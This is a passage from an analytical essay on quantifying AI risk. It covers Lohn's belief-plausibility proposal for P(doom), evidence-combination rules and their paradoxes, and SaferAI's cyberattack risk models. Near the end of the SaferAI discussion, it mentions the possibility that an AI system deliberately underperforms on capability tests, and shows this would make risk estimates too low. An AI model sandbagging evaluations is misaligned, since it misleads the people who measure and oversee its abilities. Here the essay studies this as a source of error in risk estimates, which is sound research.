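The analysts in Albuquerque treated conflicting sources in different ways, and their results had very different widths. Estimates of the risk from artificial intelligence conflict far more sharply. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1%, while concerned experts put it at 25%. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Andrew Lohn (2026) suggests that part of this gap may come from the question. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an apocalypse.) He proposes that experts report belief and plausibility as well as a probability, and he shows how an analyst could combine their answers.

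### Three numbers for each expert

Lohn begins with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and you know nothing about the other three. Your belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because you know of only one star. The plausibility is 4/6, because as many as four faces could have one. If someone insisted on a probability, you might say 1/3, the share of stars among the faces you have seen.

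He records an expert's view of AI in the same way, as a triplet $[C, N, I]$. $C$ is the expert's certainty that a catastrophe will occur, $N$ is her certainty that none will, and $I$ is her ignorance. The three add up to one, as they do for the die, whose triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. They therefore form a mass function, with $I$ as the mass on the set that contains both outcomes. The belief in catastrophe is $C$, and its plausibility is $1-N$, or $C+I$.

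To get these numbers, policymakers would still ask the expert for a probability. They would also ask how certain she is that the risk will occur, or how strong the evidence for it is, and how certain she is that it will not occur, or how strong the evidence against it is. The portion assigned to neither outcome represents ignorance.

The extra answers can distinguish between experts who give the same probability. An expert who says 25% might hold [0.25, 0.75, 0] or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. In the first case, she thinks she has the information she needs and sees a one-in-four risk. In the second, she has almost no evidence on either side, so a government would have much more reason to pay for research before acting on her figure.

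The answers might also show that people who disagree about the probability agree about part of the evidence. Lohn notes that the sceptics could hold [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], in which case they would have the same belief in catastrophe and disagree only about the case against it. He presents this only as a mathematical possibility. The concerned group cited cases in which a more intelligent species had driven a less intelligent one to extinction, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. The groups therefore seem to differ on $C$ as well as $N$, but nobody asked either group the two questions.

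An expert asked "How certain are you?" may answer with her ordinary probability rather than the strength of her evidence. If she says she is 20% certain of a catastrophe, the analyst has to decide whether the other 80% is ignorance, which gives [0.2, 0, 0.8], or certainty that there will be no catastrophe, which gives [0.2, 0.8, 0]. This choice greatly affects the result when the analyst combines several experts' opinions.

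### Dempster's rule and Yager's rule

Lohn works through an example with two experts, A and B, who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. He chose the numbers for easy arithmetic, and they aren't anyone's estimates. Dempster's rule multiplies each of A's masses by each of B's and assigns the product to the outcomes that both masses cover. If they have no outcomes in common, the product counts as conflict. The rule discards the conflict and divides each remaining product by the sum of the remaining products, so that the masses add up to one.

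Suppose first that each expert's remaining mass represents ignorance, so that the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Both experts' evidence supports catastrophe with mass 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, only A's does with mass 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12, and only B's does with mass 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17. The mass left uncommitted is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. There is no conflict, so the belief in catastrophe is 0.03 + 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.32, and its plausibility is 1.

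If each expert instead assigns the remaining mass to no catastrophe, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The experts agree on catastrophe with mass 0.03 and on no catastrophe with mass 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule divides the two agreeing masses by their sum, 0.71, which gives a belief in catastrophe of 0.042. No ignorance remains, so the plausibility is also 0.042.

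Yager's rule starts from the same products but assigns the conflict to ignorance instead of rescaling. It combines the second pair of triplets into [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. In the last two rows of the table, the analyst considers the experts only 30% reliable, so she applies discounting, which multiplies each certainty by 0.3 and assigns the rest to ignorance.

| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
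|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| The same, experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| The same, experts 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

The belief in the first row is nearly eight times that in the second, although the experts said the same thing in both cases. In the second row, the belief is also lower than either expert's own figure. Lohn explains that this is reasonable if both experts independently found evidence that no catastrophe will occur, and adds that Bayes' theorem gives the same 0.042.

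It does so only with a particular prior. Suppose A and B began with the same probability $\pi$ and then saw evidence that was independent once the true outcome was fixed. Their combined probability $p$ satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{0.15}{0.85}\times\frac{0.20}{0.80}\div\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

If both experts started at $\pi$ = 50%, then $p$ is 4.2%, because each has lowered their probability and so must have found evidence against catastrophe. If both started at 1%, each has found strong evidence for catastrophe, and $p$ is 81%. Dempster's rule with no ignorance treats any probability below 50% as evidence against the event, which is strange when an expert gives catastrophe a 15% chance and most people give it 1%. A Bayesian who objects that belief functions hide a prior can point to this calculation.

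### Ten experts and the same papers

The effect grows with the number of experts. Suppose ten experts each assign 15% to catastrophe. If they assign the other 85% to ignorance, the combined belief in catastrophe is $1-0.85^{10}$, or about 0.80. If they assign it to no catastrophe, the combined odds of catastrophe are $(0.15/0.85)^{10}$, which gives a probability of about 3 in 100 million.

Either figure could be correct if the evidence came from ten separate sources. Ten weak but unrelated signs of danger may add up to a strong case, and ten unrelated reasons for confidence may nearly rule the danger out. But people who study AI risk read many of the same papers and talk to one another. The combined figure therefore depends on how many independent opinions the ten experts represent, which nobody has measured. If all ten based their views on the same articles, the analyst has counted one opinion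 ten times, and the combined figure should stay at 15%. If they represent three independent opinions, the belief on the first reading is 0.39 and the probability on the second is 0.5%.

Bayesians also need the experts' evidence to be independent for this calculation. If ten experts had each moved from 10% to 15% on separate evidence, multiplying the prior odds by their ten likelihood ratios would give a probability of 92%, and the figure would be just as worthless if they had all read the same article. But the Bayesian can at least model the overlap, which Dempster's rule has no way to include, by specifying how likely the experts are to be wrong together. She would have to guess at that, but readers could see the guess.

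Discounting only partly solves the problem. With a reliability of 30%, each of the ten experts contributes [0.045, 0.255, 0.7], and combining these by Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.037 and a plausibility of 0.080. This is far less extreme than 3 in 100 million, but ignorance has dropped from 70% to 4%, even though the ten experts together may know no more than one of them does alone.

Yager's rule has a fault that Dempster's rule lacks, because its result depends on whether the analyst combines the experts all at once or one at a time. If she combines all ten undiscounted experts at once, almost all the conflict goes into ignorance, and the plausibility of catastrophe is 0.80. If she adds them one at a time, later experts' opinions replace some of the ignorance that earlier conflicts produced, and the plausibility is 0.17.

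### Logarithmic pooling

Lohn recognises that both rules require independent experts. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, he recommends logarithmic pooling. The analyst assigns the experts weights that sum to one, raises each expert's masses to the power of that expert's weight, multiplies the results entry by entry, and rescales them to sum to one. With two equally weighted experts, each entry before rescaling is the square root of the product of their masses. The discounted triplets of A and B, [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7], become [0.052, 0.248, 0.7].

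Ten identical triplets now combine to the same triplet, which is appropriate if the experts all read the same papers. But ten experts with separate evidence also count for no more than one, so the analyst has to decide beforehand whether the evidence is shared or separate. In AI risk it is usually partly shared and partly separate, and neither method covers that case.

Lohn prefers logarithmic pooling to averaging because it has external Bayesianity, which he describes as meaning that the order in which one combines experts doesn't matter. He says averaging lacks this property, but in his example averaging meets that condition, at least with equal weights. The example has a third expert, with probability $c$. If the analyst averages $a$ and $b$ and then averages the result with $c$, she gets $(a+b+2c)/4$. She gets the same result if she averages $a$ with $c$ and $b$ with $c$, and then averages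 those two numbers.

In statistics, a pooling method is externally Bayesian if it gives the same result whether the experts update on new evidence before the analyst pools their opinions or the analyst updates the pooled opinion afterwards, provided everyone agrees on how strongly the evidence points to each outcome. To see the difference the order can make, suppose the sceptics, at 0.1%, and the concerned group, at 25%, learn of a finding that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not.

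| Method | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic pooling | 15.4% | 15.4% |
| Averaging | 58.9% | 39.0% |

Logarithmic pooling has this advantage for probabilities. It loses the advantage for triplets that contain ignorance if the analyst pools them entry by entry, as the brief does, and updates them by Dempster's rule. Suppose two experts hold [0.1, 0.1, 0.8] and [0.8, 0.1, 0.1], and the new evidence is [0.5, 0, 0.5]. The resulting belief is 0.69 if the analyst pools first and 0.77 if the analyst updates first.

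Masses of zero cause a worse problem. If the analyst assigns A's remaining mass to ignorance and B's to "no catastrophe", she pools [0.15, 0, 0.85] with [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The products for "no catastrophe" and ignorance are both zero, so rescaling gives [1, 0, 0], which means certain catastrophe, even though the experts gave it only 15% and 20%. The analyst can prevent this by replacing zeros with small positive masses, but the answer then depends on how small they are.

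### Zadeh's two doctors

Dempster's rule is known for a similar failure. Lohn cites the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh's *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986) on the paradoxes of combination. The most famous of these involves two doctors, and *Zadeh Example*, a documentation page for a statistical software package, gives the numbers. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives 1% to a brain tumour. The other is 99% sure of concussion and gives 1% to a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both allow, with a mass of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule discards the remaining 0.9999 as conflict and divides 0.0001 by itself, which gives a belief of 1 in a diagnosis that both doctors thought very unlikely.

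Suppose one expert is 99% sure that AI progress will stall, and another is 99% sure that it will continue under good control. Each assigns the remaining 1% to catastrophe. Combining their opinions with Dempster's rule makes catastrophe certain, because it is the only outcome both consider possible.

A Bayesian who multiplied the doctors' probabilities, starting from equal priors, would also conclude that the patient has a tumour. If each doctor has truly excluded the other's diagnosis, only a tumour remains. The objection is that nobody should believe both doctors are so reliable after they have contradicted each other. Defenders of Dempster's rule therefore discount the sources before combining them. If the analyst considers each doctor 90% reliable, the belief in a tumour falls to about 1%, while meningitis and concussion get 47% each. The documentation instead remodels the example and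 gets the result of the disjunctive rule, which assumes only that at least one source is right. Under that rule, the belief in a tumour is 0.0001 and its plausibility is 0.02.

Both repairs give sensible answers, but the analyst has to choose between them and other repairs. Sentz and Ferson's *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2002) surveys rules for combining sources that may conflict. The computer scientist Milan Daniel says that users of belief functions often misunderstand points such as the dependence of sources, their reliability and the conflict between them. Zadeh's example is mainly a warning against trusting sources completely. The AI experts who have read the same papers are a harder case, because they may not conflict at all, and the analyst could not tell from the arithmetic that their opinions are not independent.

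### Pearl's critique

*Reasoning with Belief Functions* (Judea Pearl, 1990), the most thorough Bayesian criticism from this period, argues that the belief in a statement measures the probability that the available evidence proves it, which Pearl calls a "probability of provability". An engineer testing a circuit usually wants to know how likely a component is to be faulty, and she will replace the wrong parts if she relies on the probability that she can prove a fault.

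Pearl illustrates the difference with a story about a sandwich. Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich and will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter has no idea, so he tosses a fair coin to choose his guess. Paul has a 50% chance of winning with either filling, so he considers his chance to be 50%. But his belief in winning, in the technical sense, is zero, because neither result of the toss proves that he will win while the filling is unknown. If Mary tells him the filling, his belief rises to 0.5, whether it is ham or turkey.

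This is irrational for anyone who acts on beliefs, because they would pay for information when they already knew how every possible answer would affect them. Pearl relates it to the sure-thing principle, according to which a person who would choose the same action after every possible result of an experiment should choose it without running the experiment. A ministry that restricted AI systems whenever the belief in catastrophe passed some threshold could break this principle by commissioning a study when it knew that any finding would push the belief over the threshold.

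In another of his examples, the interval vanishes without justification. One of three prisoners is guilty, each with probability 1/3. The first prisoner learns from the jailer that the second is innocent. If the first prisoner is guilty, the jailer could have named either of the others, and nobody knows which he would have preferred. The first prisoner's probability of guilt could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 1/2. But Dempster's rule gives a belief and a plausibility of exactly 1/2, as though the analyst knew how the jailer chooses. Readers of a risk report who measured ignorance by the gap between belief and plausibility would think there was none.

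Supporters of belief functions replied to Pearl. Shafer argued that an analyst should not use Dempster's rule to combine two belief functions if more than one of them depends on a permanent link between the evidence and the question, meaning one that holds whatever the evidence turns out to be. He thought this restriction ruled out the three prisoners problem. In *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, Pearl objected that he could find no clear test for such links, and asked for one that would exclude the prisoners without excluding most practical uses. The usual advice to combine only distinct items of evidence is sound, but it has the same weakness when applied to AI experts, because it is hard to follow without a way to tell how distinct their reasons are.

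The Belgian researcher Philippe Smets gave a more radical answer, treating belief as a measure in its own right, with no underlying probability that it could get wrong. On this view, a belief of zero in Paul's winning is correct because no evidence guarantees a win. This answers the complaint that the figure is inaccurate, but not the problem of how to make decisions with it. According to Pearl, all the discussants acknowledged problems in using belief functions to guide action. Smets himself warned that using them blindly could be "very dangerous indeed".

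Pearl saw some use for belief functions. In a message to other researchers, *Re: Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions*, Pearl (1999) recalled that his interpretation of the theory had settled his difficulties with it and helped him see where it would be useful. Lohn quotes Pearl's earlier praise of belief functions as a rich language for describing evidence, close to the way people summarise what they have observed. But Pearl went on to say that the methods for turning this evidence into a state of belief fit for decisions cannot use that richness, and that simpler likelihood-based methods compete with them.

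So Pearl's praise supports the two questions much better than it supports the combination rules. An expert can usefully say that the evidence for catastrophe and the evidence against it are both weak. That statement is about evidence, and it is useful without a rule for combining it with the statements of nine colleagues.

### From the triplet to one probability

To give a policymaker a single probability, someone has to decide how to treat ignorance. Lohn uses the formula $p=C/(C+N)$, which leaves it out and gives 0.25 for [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. The formula in effect assumes that the missing evidence would divide between the two sides in the same proportion as the existing evidence. For the die, this means assuming that the three hidden faces resemble the three visible ones, which is fairly reasonable. But when the two sides together hold only 0.4% of the mass, the probability depends entirely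 on a tiny amount of evidence.

Smets proposed a conversion, now usually called the pignistic transformation, that divides ignorance equally among the possible outcomes. Half of the 0.996 assigned to ignorance goes to catastrophe, which brings its probability to about 0.50. But the result depends on how the analyst lists the outcomes. If she splits "no catastrophe" into "AI progress stalls" and "AI remains under control", and the ignorance covers all three outcomes, catastrophe gets a third of it and its probability falls to 0.33.

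Pearl's conversion makes the prior explicit. He turns the masses into likelihoods, adding up all the mass compatible with each outcome. The evidence then multiplies the prior odds of catastrophe by

$$L=\frac{C+I}{N+I}.$$

For [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], this gives 0.997/0.999, so the evidence leaves any prior almost unchanged. The table shows the results of all three methods for three triplets that Lohn gives as possible meanings of "25%".

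| Triplet | $C/(C+N)$ | Ignorance split equally | Pearl, prior of 1% | Pearl, prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 0.3% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 25% | 50% | 1.0% | 50% |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 100% | 63% | 1.3% | 57% |

In a footnote, Lohn says that from a Bayesian perspective, ignorance is effectively a uniform prior of 0.5. The second row shows that this can't justify his formula, because a prior of 0.5 stays at about 0.5 when there is almost no evidence. The formula does even worse in the third row, where an expert with modest evidence for catastrophe, none against it and a great deal of ignorance comes out as certain that it will happen.

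The two groups in the forecasting study show how much the result depends on this choice. With the triplets that assign both groups the same belief, Lohn's formula returns their original probabilities of 0.1% and 25%. Splitting the ignorance equally gives 25% and 50%, which reduces a 250-fold disagreement to a twofold one even though neither group has learned anything new.

If the remainder is read as ignorance, the ten experts' combined belief is 0.80, which under Pearl's method multiplies the prior odds of catastrophe by 5.1. A policymaker who started at 1% should move to 4.9%, and one who started at 50% should move to 84%. Even these increases assume that the ten experts have separate evidence. The 0.80 measures the strength of the evidence rather than the probability of disaster, which also depends on the prior.

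This is the clearest case so far for the charge that bounds postpone the choice of a prior. Supporters have granted much of it, though Thomas Strat (1990), in *Decision Analysis Using Belief Functions*, points out that when information is insufficient, no theory can recommend an action without further assumptions. This applies to Bayesian theory too, and the triplet at least keeps the assumption separate from the evidence. Readers can tell from [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], but not from a bare "25%", that the prior will determine the result.

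### What the brief concedes

Lohn acknowledges that no combination technique is always the right one, and that different techniques can give very different and sometimes paradoxical answers. He calls this an important shortcoming. He also warns against automatically reading belief and plausibility as lower and upper bounds on a probability, because combining conflicting expert opinions can make that interpretation invalid.

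Lohn also concedes that the new questions are no easier to answer than the old one, since all of them try to "quantify the unknowable". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that extinction through AI is too unlike past events for anyone to infer its odds from experience, so numerical estimates lack the justification that policy needs. An expert's 0.003 for "certainty of no catastrophe" seems just as vulnerable to this argument as a probability, and may be more so because, as Lohn acknowledges, analysts have had much more practice in estimating and calibrating probabilities. He sees a possible advantage in that it may be easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether her claim is true, as it can be with witnesses in court.

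Lohn's proposal is meant mainly to help people think and communicate about the risk more clearly, rather than to improve accuracy, so how they present the numbers matters a lot. He expects that great ignorance may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and so lead to more aggressive policy. With [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], the plausibility of catastrophe is 0.997, but the plausibility of no catastrophe is 0.999. A minister who hears only the first figure will be alarmed by a number that comes almost entirely from the expert's ignorance. If the minister hears both, he will understand that the expert meant she could rule out hardly anything.

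According to Lohn, the researchers who ran the Forecasting Research Institute's study wrote in a 2025 *Risk Analysis* article that future work should give more weight to alternative frameworks, including the techniques in his brief. He also says that he has not yet seen anyone explore belief and plausibility for AI risk. A trial would take little extra work, since a survey that already asks for probabilities could add the two questions. Researchers could then check whether experts who report more ignorance change their minds more when new evidence arrives, as they should if the third number in the triplet is meaningful.

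## Repeated variables and unknown dependence in an AI cyberattack estimate

An expert who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% has judged a long chain of events all at once. Analysts can instead divide a risk into steps and estimate each one separately. In December 2025, SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, published models that do this for AI-assisted cyberattacks.

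The models give probabilities rather than bounds. An analyst who redid the calculation with ranges would face two of the causes of needlessly wide bounds that Bayesians complain about: a formula that contains the same quantity twice, and a lack of information about how the steps depend on each other.

### From attack steps to yearly losses

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, explain the method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In each case they estimate

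$$\text{yearly loss}=\text{attackers}\times\text{attempts per attacker}\times P(\text{success})\times\text{damage per success}.$$

The researchers estimate the chance of success using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network, gaining higher privileges and moving data out. They generally include a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack, and they treat each one as either succeeding or failing.

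The estimate starts with a baseline for attackers who get no real help from AI, based on incident data, case studies and an expert's review. The next step is to estimate how each factor would change if the attackers had an AI system that could solve a given test problem. The problems come from the benchmarks Cybench, which has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. For each factor and each problem, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and her confidence that the true value lies between those two.

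Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. They made their estimates, discussed them and then estimated again. The scenario has ten factors and uses five problems from each benchmark, so each expert had 50 judgements to make in each round. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted a language model to answer as five invented experts.

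The researchers fit a curve to each answer and combine the curves by Monte Carlo simulation. In each round, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values. Many rounds produce a distribution of yearly losses. In seven of the nine scenarios, the average loss was higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than without AI. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

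In the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the average loss fell. Part of the explanation was that the simulated experts expected AI tools to get in the way of skilled attackers. But they had also given narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, and this lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the researchers use a curve with the mean

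$$\mu=\frac{a+4m+b}{6},$$

where $m$ is the best guess and $a$ and $b$ are the limits. A best guess of 10 with limits of 2 and 100 has a mean of 23.7. With limits of 5 and 20, the same best guess has a mean of 10.8. Bayesians object that bounds can widen for reasons unrelated to the risk, but here the width of a range also changed a single-number estimate.

In the method paper, Murray and colleagues considered methods based on bounds, including belief functions. They granted that these methods represent ranges and ignorance cleanly, but warned that the calculations can be demanding. They instead chose a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows link variables and each variable's probability depends on the variables pointing to it.

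### The same quantity twice

Suppose each attempt to break into a company's network uses either phishing or a flaw in the company's public software, but not both. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds by phishing and $q$ the chance that it succeeds through a flaw. Phishing's share of all break-ins is then $p/(p+q)$, which could help the company choose between training its staff and patching its software. The experts put $p$ between 0.1 and 0.3, and $q$ between 0.2 and 0.4.

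Interval arithmetic carries out each operation on the ranges in turn. The sum $p+q$ lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and dividing the range for $p$ by this range gives a share between 0.14 and 1.0. The upper limit would mean that phishing accounts for every break-in, which is impossible because at least 20% of attempts get in through a flaw. This limit comes from $0.3/(0.1+0.2)$, where $p$ is 0.3 in the numerator and 0.1 in the denominator. If $p$ has the same value in both places, the share runs from $0.1/(0.1+0.4)=0.2$ to $0.3/(0.3+0.2)=0.6$.

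A formula in the SaferAI papers has the same problem. For the chance that at least one of two independent techniques works, the cyber report gives $P(A)+P(B)-P(A)P(B)$, and the method paper gives a version equivalent to $1-(1-P(A))(1-P(B))$. The two formulas always agree for single numbers, but they can differ for ranges. If $P(A)$ is between 0.1 and 0.3 and $P(B)$ is between 0.2 and 0.4, interval arithmetic gives 0.18 to 0.68 for the first formula and 0.28 to 0.58 for the second. Only the second range is correct, because each probability appears just once in that formula.

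The easiest fix is to rewrite the formula so that each quantity occurs only once. The share of break-ins can be written as $1/(1+q/p)$, for which interval arithmetic gives exactly 0.2 to 0.6. But many formulas cannot be rewritten this way. For example, no simple rearrangement of $Y=(a+b)^a$, from the Sandia problem, removes the second $a$.

Another fix is to split the range of the repeated quantity into pieces, calculate an interval for each piece, and take the span of the results. With $p$ in two pieces, the share runs from 0.17 to 0.75. With ten pieces it runs from 0.19 to 0.63, and with a hundred the interval is almost exact. The result always contains the true range, but the number of calculations grows quickly when several quantities repeat. Splitting the ranges of ten quantities into ten pieces each produces ten billion combinations.

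An analyst can also search directly for the smallest and largest values. Phishing's share rises with $p$ and falls with $q$, so she needs only two calculations. The same is true of a chain of attack steps, however long, because a higher chance of success at any step raises the chance that the whole attack succeeds. If she doesn't know whether increasing each quantity raises or lowers the result, she may have to try every combination of endpoints, and 30 ranges have about a billion. The SaferAI models often contain tens of parameters. For more irregular formulas, the extremes may not be at the endpoints, and a search that misses them gives bounds that are too narrow. This happened to the two groups in Albuquerque who reported 0.79 instead of 0.692. Plain interval arithmetic is safer in this respect, since it can only make the bounds too wide.

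Monte Carlo simulation avoids the problem because each round uses one value of $p$ wherever $p$ occurs. This is a practical advantage for the Bayesian, although she must first supply distributions for $p$ and $q$.

The fault is in the computation. An assessor who believes the two ranges is committed to a share between 0.2 and 0.6, and the theory of lower and upper probabilities doesn't support the wider interval. But readers see only the published bounds, and in a large model they cannot easily tell how much of the width comes from the arithmetic.

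The researchers measure "efficacy uplift" by dividing the chance of a successful attack with AI by the chance without it. They do not ask for new estimates of steps with a baseline chance of at least 85%, so these steps have the same value in both chances and should cancel. If an analyst gave three such steps a range of 0.85 to 0.95 each and did not cancel them, those steps alone would produce an uplift range of 0.72 to 1.40, although the model assumes that AI has no effect on them.

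### Four steps with unknown dependence

Interval arithmetic mishandles a repeated quantity because it treats the occurrences as unrelated when they are identical. The steps of an attack are usually partly related, and an analyst may not know how closely.

Take an attack with four steps, each of which succeeds in 30% of attempts. If the steps are independent, so that success at one has no bearing on success at another, the whole attack succeeds with probability $0.3^4=0.0081$. If the analyst assumes nothing about dependence, she can use the bounds named after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For $n$ steps with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$,

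$$\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i-(n-1)\Bigr)\ \le\ P(\text{all succeed})\ \le\ \min_i p_i.$$

The upper bound is 0.3, because the attack cannot succeed more often than its least likely step. The lower bound is 0, because each step fails in 70% of attempts, and failures at different steps could together cover every attempt. The bounds are proportionally much tighter when each step is likely to succeed. If each of the four steps has a 0.9 probability of success, the bounds are 0.6 and 0.9, and assuming independence gives 0.66.

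For alternative routes, where one success is enough, the corresponding formula is

$$\max_i p_i\ \le\ P(\text{at least one succeeds})\ \le\ \min\Bigl(1,\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\Bigr).$$

Both pairs of bounds are the best possible, because some form of dependence reaches each limit.

Now suppose that half the attackers are skilled and succeed at each step with probability 0.5, while the other half succeed with probability 0.1. Each step still succeeds in 30% of attempts overall. For any one attacker the steps are independent, but skill is a common cause that links them across the whole group. The attack now succeeds with probability

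$$\tfrac12(0.5^4)+\tfrac12(0.1^4)=0.031,$$

which is nearly four times the figure for independence. The first step filters the attackers: five out of six who pass it are skilled, so the chance of passing the second step is 0.43, not 0.3. With ten steps instead of four, the common cause makes success 83 times as likely as independence would suggest.

### What the SaferAI models assume

The SaferAI researchers know that attack steps depend on each other, so they do not simply multiply overall success rates. They ask for the chance of success at each step on the condition that the previous step succeeded. This follows the chain rule of probability,

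$$P(s_1,\dots,s_n)=P(s_1)\,P(s_2\mid s_1)\cdots P(s_n\mid s_1,\dots,s_{n-1}),$$

which is exact for any kind of dependence. In the example with two groups of attackers, the four factors are 0.30, 0.43, 0.48 and 0.50, and their product is 0.031. An expert who can supply these conditional figures has no need of Fréchet's bounds.

The chain rule conditions each probability on success at all the earlier steps, but the researchers' question mentions only the previous one. In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues argue that this makes no difference, because a failure at any step ends the attack. That is correct if nobody can reach a step without passing all those before it. But they also say the steps in the formula need not follow the order of the attack. If they don't, success at the "previous" step may not imply success at the other earlier steps. In the example, an expert who took the question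 literally would answer 0.43 at each step after the first, which gives an overall estimate of 0.024 instead of 0.031. If the expert forgot the condition, the estimate would be 0.0081.

The question is also hard because a tactic such as moving between computers may occur several times in one attack, and the expert has to combine all those occurrences in her head. The report also acknowledges that the models cannot represent a step that partly succeeds, for example when an intruder gets in but leaves traces that make later steps harder.

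The researchers do assume independence for alternative techniques, where the error goes the other way. If two routes each work 30% of the time, independence gives a 51% chance that at least one works. With the skilled and unskilled attackers, the chance is 47%, because the same people tend to succeed by both routes. Assuming independence can therefore be the more cautious choice.

The models also leave out any link between the number of attackers and their chance of success, although the method paper notes that easier attacks should attract more people. Suppose there are either 100 or 300 attackers, each making one attempt, and the chance of success is either 1% or 3%, with each value equally likely. If the two quantities are independent, the expected number of successful attacks is 4. If 100 attackers always goes with 1% and 300 with 3%, it is 5.

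Murray and colleagues worry most about a common cause that lies outside the attack. All their estimates start from tests of what AI systems can do. If the testers fail to bring out a system's full abilities, or the system deliberately performs badly, every model will understate the risk at once. They expect this possibility, once they include it, to outweigh any other parameter. In the four-step attack, if there is a 20% chance that the tests are misleading, and each step succeeds half the time when they are, the average chance of a successful attack rises from 0.0081 to 0.019. Two-thirds of the new figure comes from the case in which the tests are misleading.

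### A world that no one believes in

Bayesians object that Fréchet's upper bound relies on an assumption no one believes. For the four-step attack to succeed 30% of the time, the same 30% of attempts would have to succeed at every step. Anyone who got into the network would then always gain higher privileges, move between computers and escape with the data. The lower bound is just as hard to believe, because it requires the attack never to work although each of its steps often does. A risk report that gives the range from 0 to 0.3 treats both cases as possible, and a Bayesian would say the analyst knows that neither is realistic.

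Ferson and his colleagues, who recommended p-boxes partly for problems with unknown dependence, reply that independence is an assumption too, and that making it can understate a risk with no visible sign. Nothing about the figure of 0.0081 suggests that differences in attackers' skill could quadruple it. Running the simulation for longer would not help, since every round would use the same assumption. Putting a range around each 0.3 would not reveal the problem either, because the ranges would show uncertainty about each step's probability but not about the dependence between steps.

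This is a good reply to an analyst who assumes independence for convenience, but a careful Bayesian can instead model the attackers' skill. She then has to decide how much that skill varies between attackers, and several answers fit a success rate of 30% at each step.

| Assumption about the four steps | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.0081 |
| Half the attackers at 0.4, half at 0.2 | 0.014 |
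| Half at 0.5, half at 0.1 | 0.031 |
| A quarter at 0.9, the rest at 0.1 | 0.16 |
| No assumption | 0 to 0.3 |

The fourth row could describe a plausible mix of a few professional groups and many amateurs, and its result is more than half the upper bound. Choosing among the middle rows means choosing a prior about attackers, and the 30% success rates don't help with that choice. The SaferAI researchers reduce this problem by building separate models for different types of attacker, so that skill varies less within each one. The upper bound would look less absurd in a single model that covered every type.

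### Narrowing the bounds with partial knowledge

An analyst usually knows something about dependence. She may be confident that it is non-negative, meaning that success at earlier steps never makes success at a later one less likely. Each conditional probability is then at least 0.3, so the lower bound rises from 0 to 0.0081. The upper bound stays at 0.3, because steps that always succeed or fail together also have non-negative dependence. This knowledge shows that independence is the most optimistic case, but it helps less than it seems to for someone worried about underestimating the risk.

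Even this assumption can fail, because a noisy break-in may alert the defenders and make the later steps harder. The true figure could then be below 0.0081.

To lower the upper bound, she needs a limit on how strong the dependence is. Suppose the experts agree that after an attacker has passed all the earlier steps, his chance of passing the next one is at most 0.6. The upper bound then falls to $0.3\times0.6^3=0.065$. If she also assumes non-negative dependence, the range is 0.0081 to 0.065, which includes the case of skilled and unskilled attackers but excludes the case of the few professionals at 0.9.

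Records can also set an upper bound on the attack's chance of success. If they showed that two particular steps succeed together in 13% of attempts, the whole attack could succeed in at most 13%, whatever happened at the other steps.

A Bayesian may rightly say that the limit of 0.6 is a judgement, just like her prior. But it is a weaker judgement than a full description of how skill varies, and experts who disagree about the right row of the table may still accept it. Asking about conditional probabilities, as the SaferAI researchers do, and accepting ranges as answers would combine the best features of both approaches.

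### Common causes in a Bayesian network

In January 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed making dependence more central to AI risk models. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed the limits that AI companies set for dangerous cyber abilities and found that most used vague words such as "meaningful" and treated a system as above or below the line, without giving a probability. They proposed a Bayesian network that estimates how likely AI-assisted attacks are to cross a level society should not tolerate.

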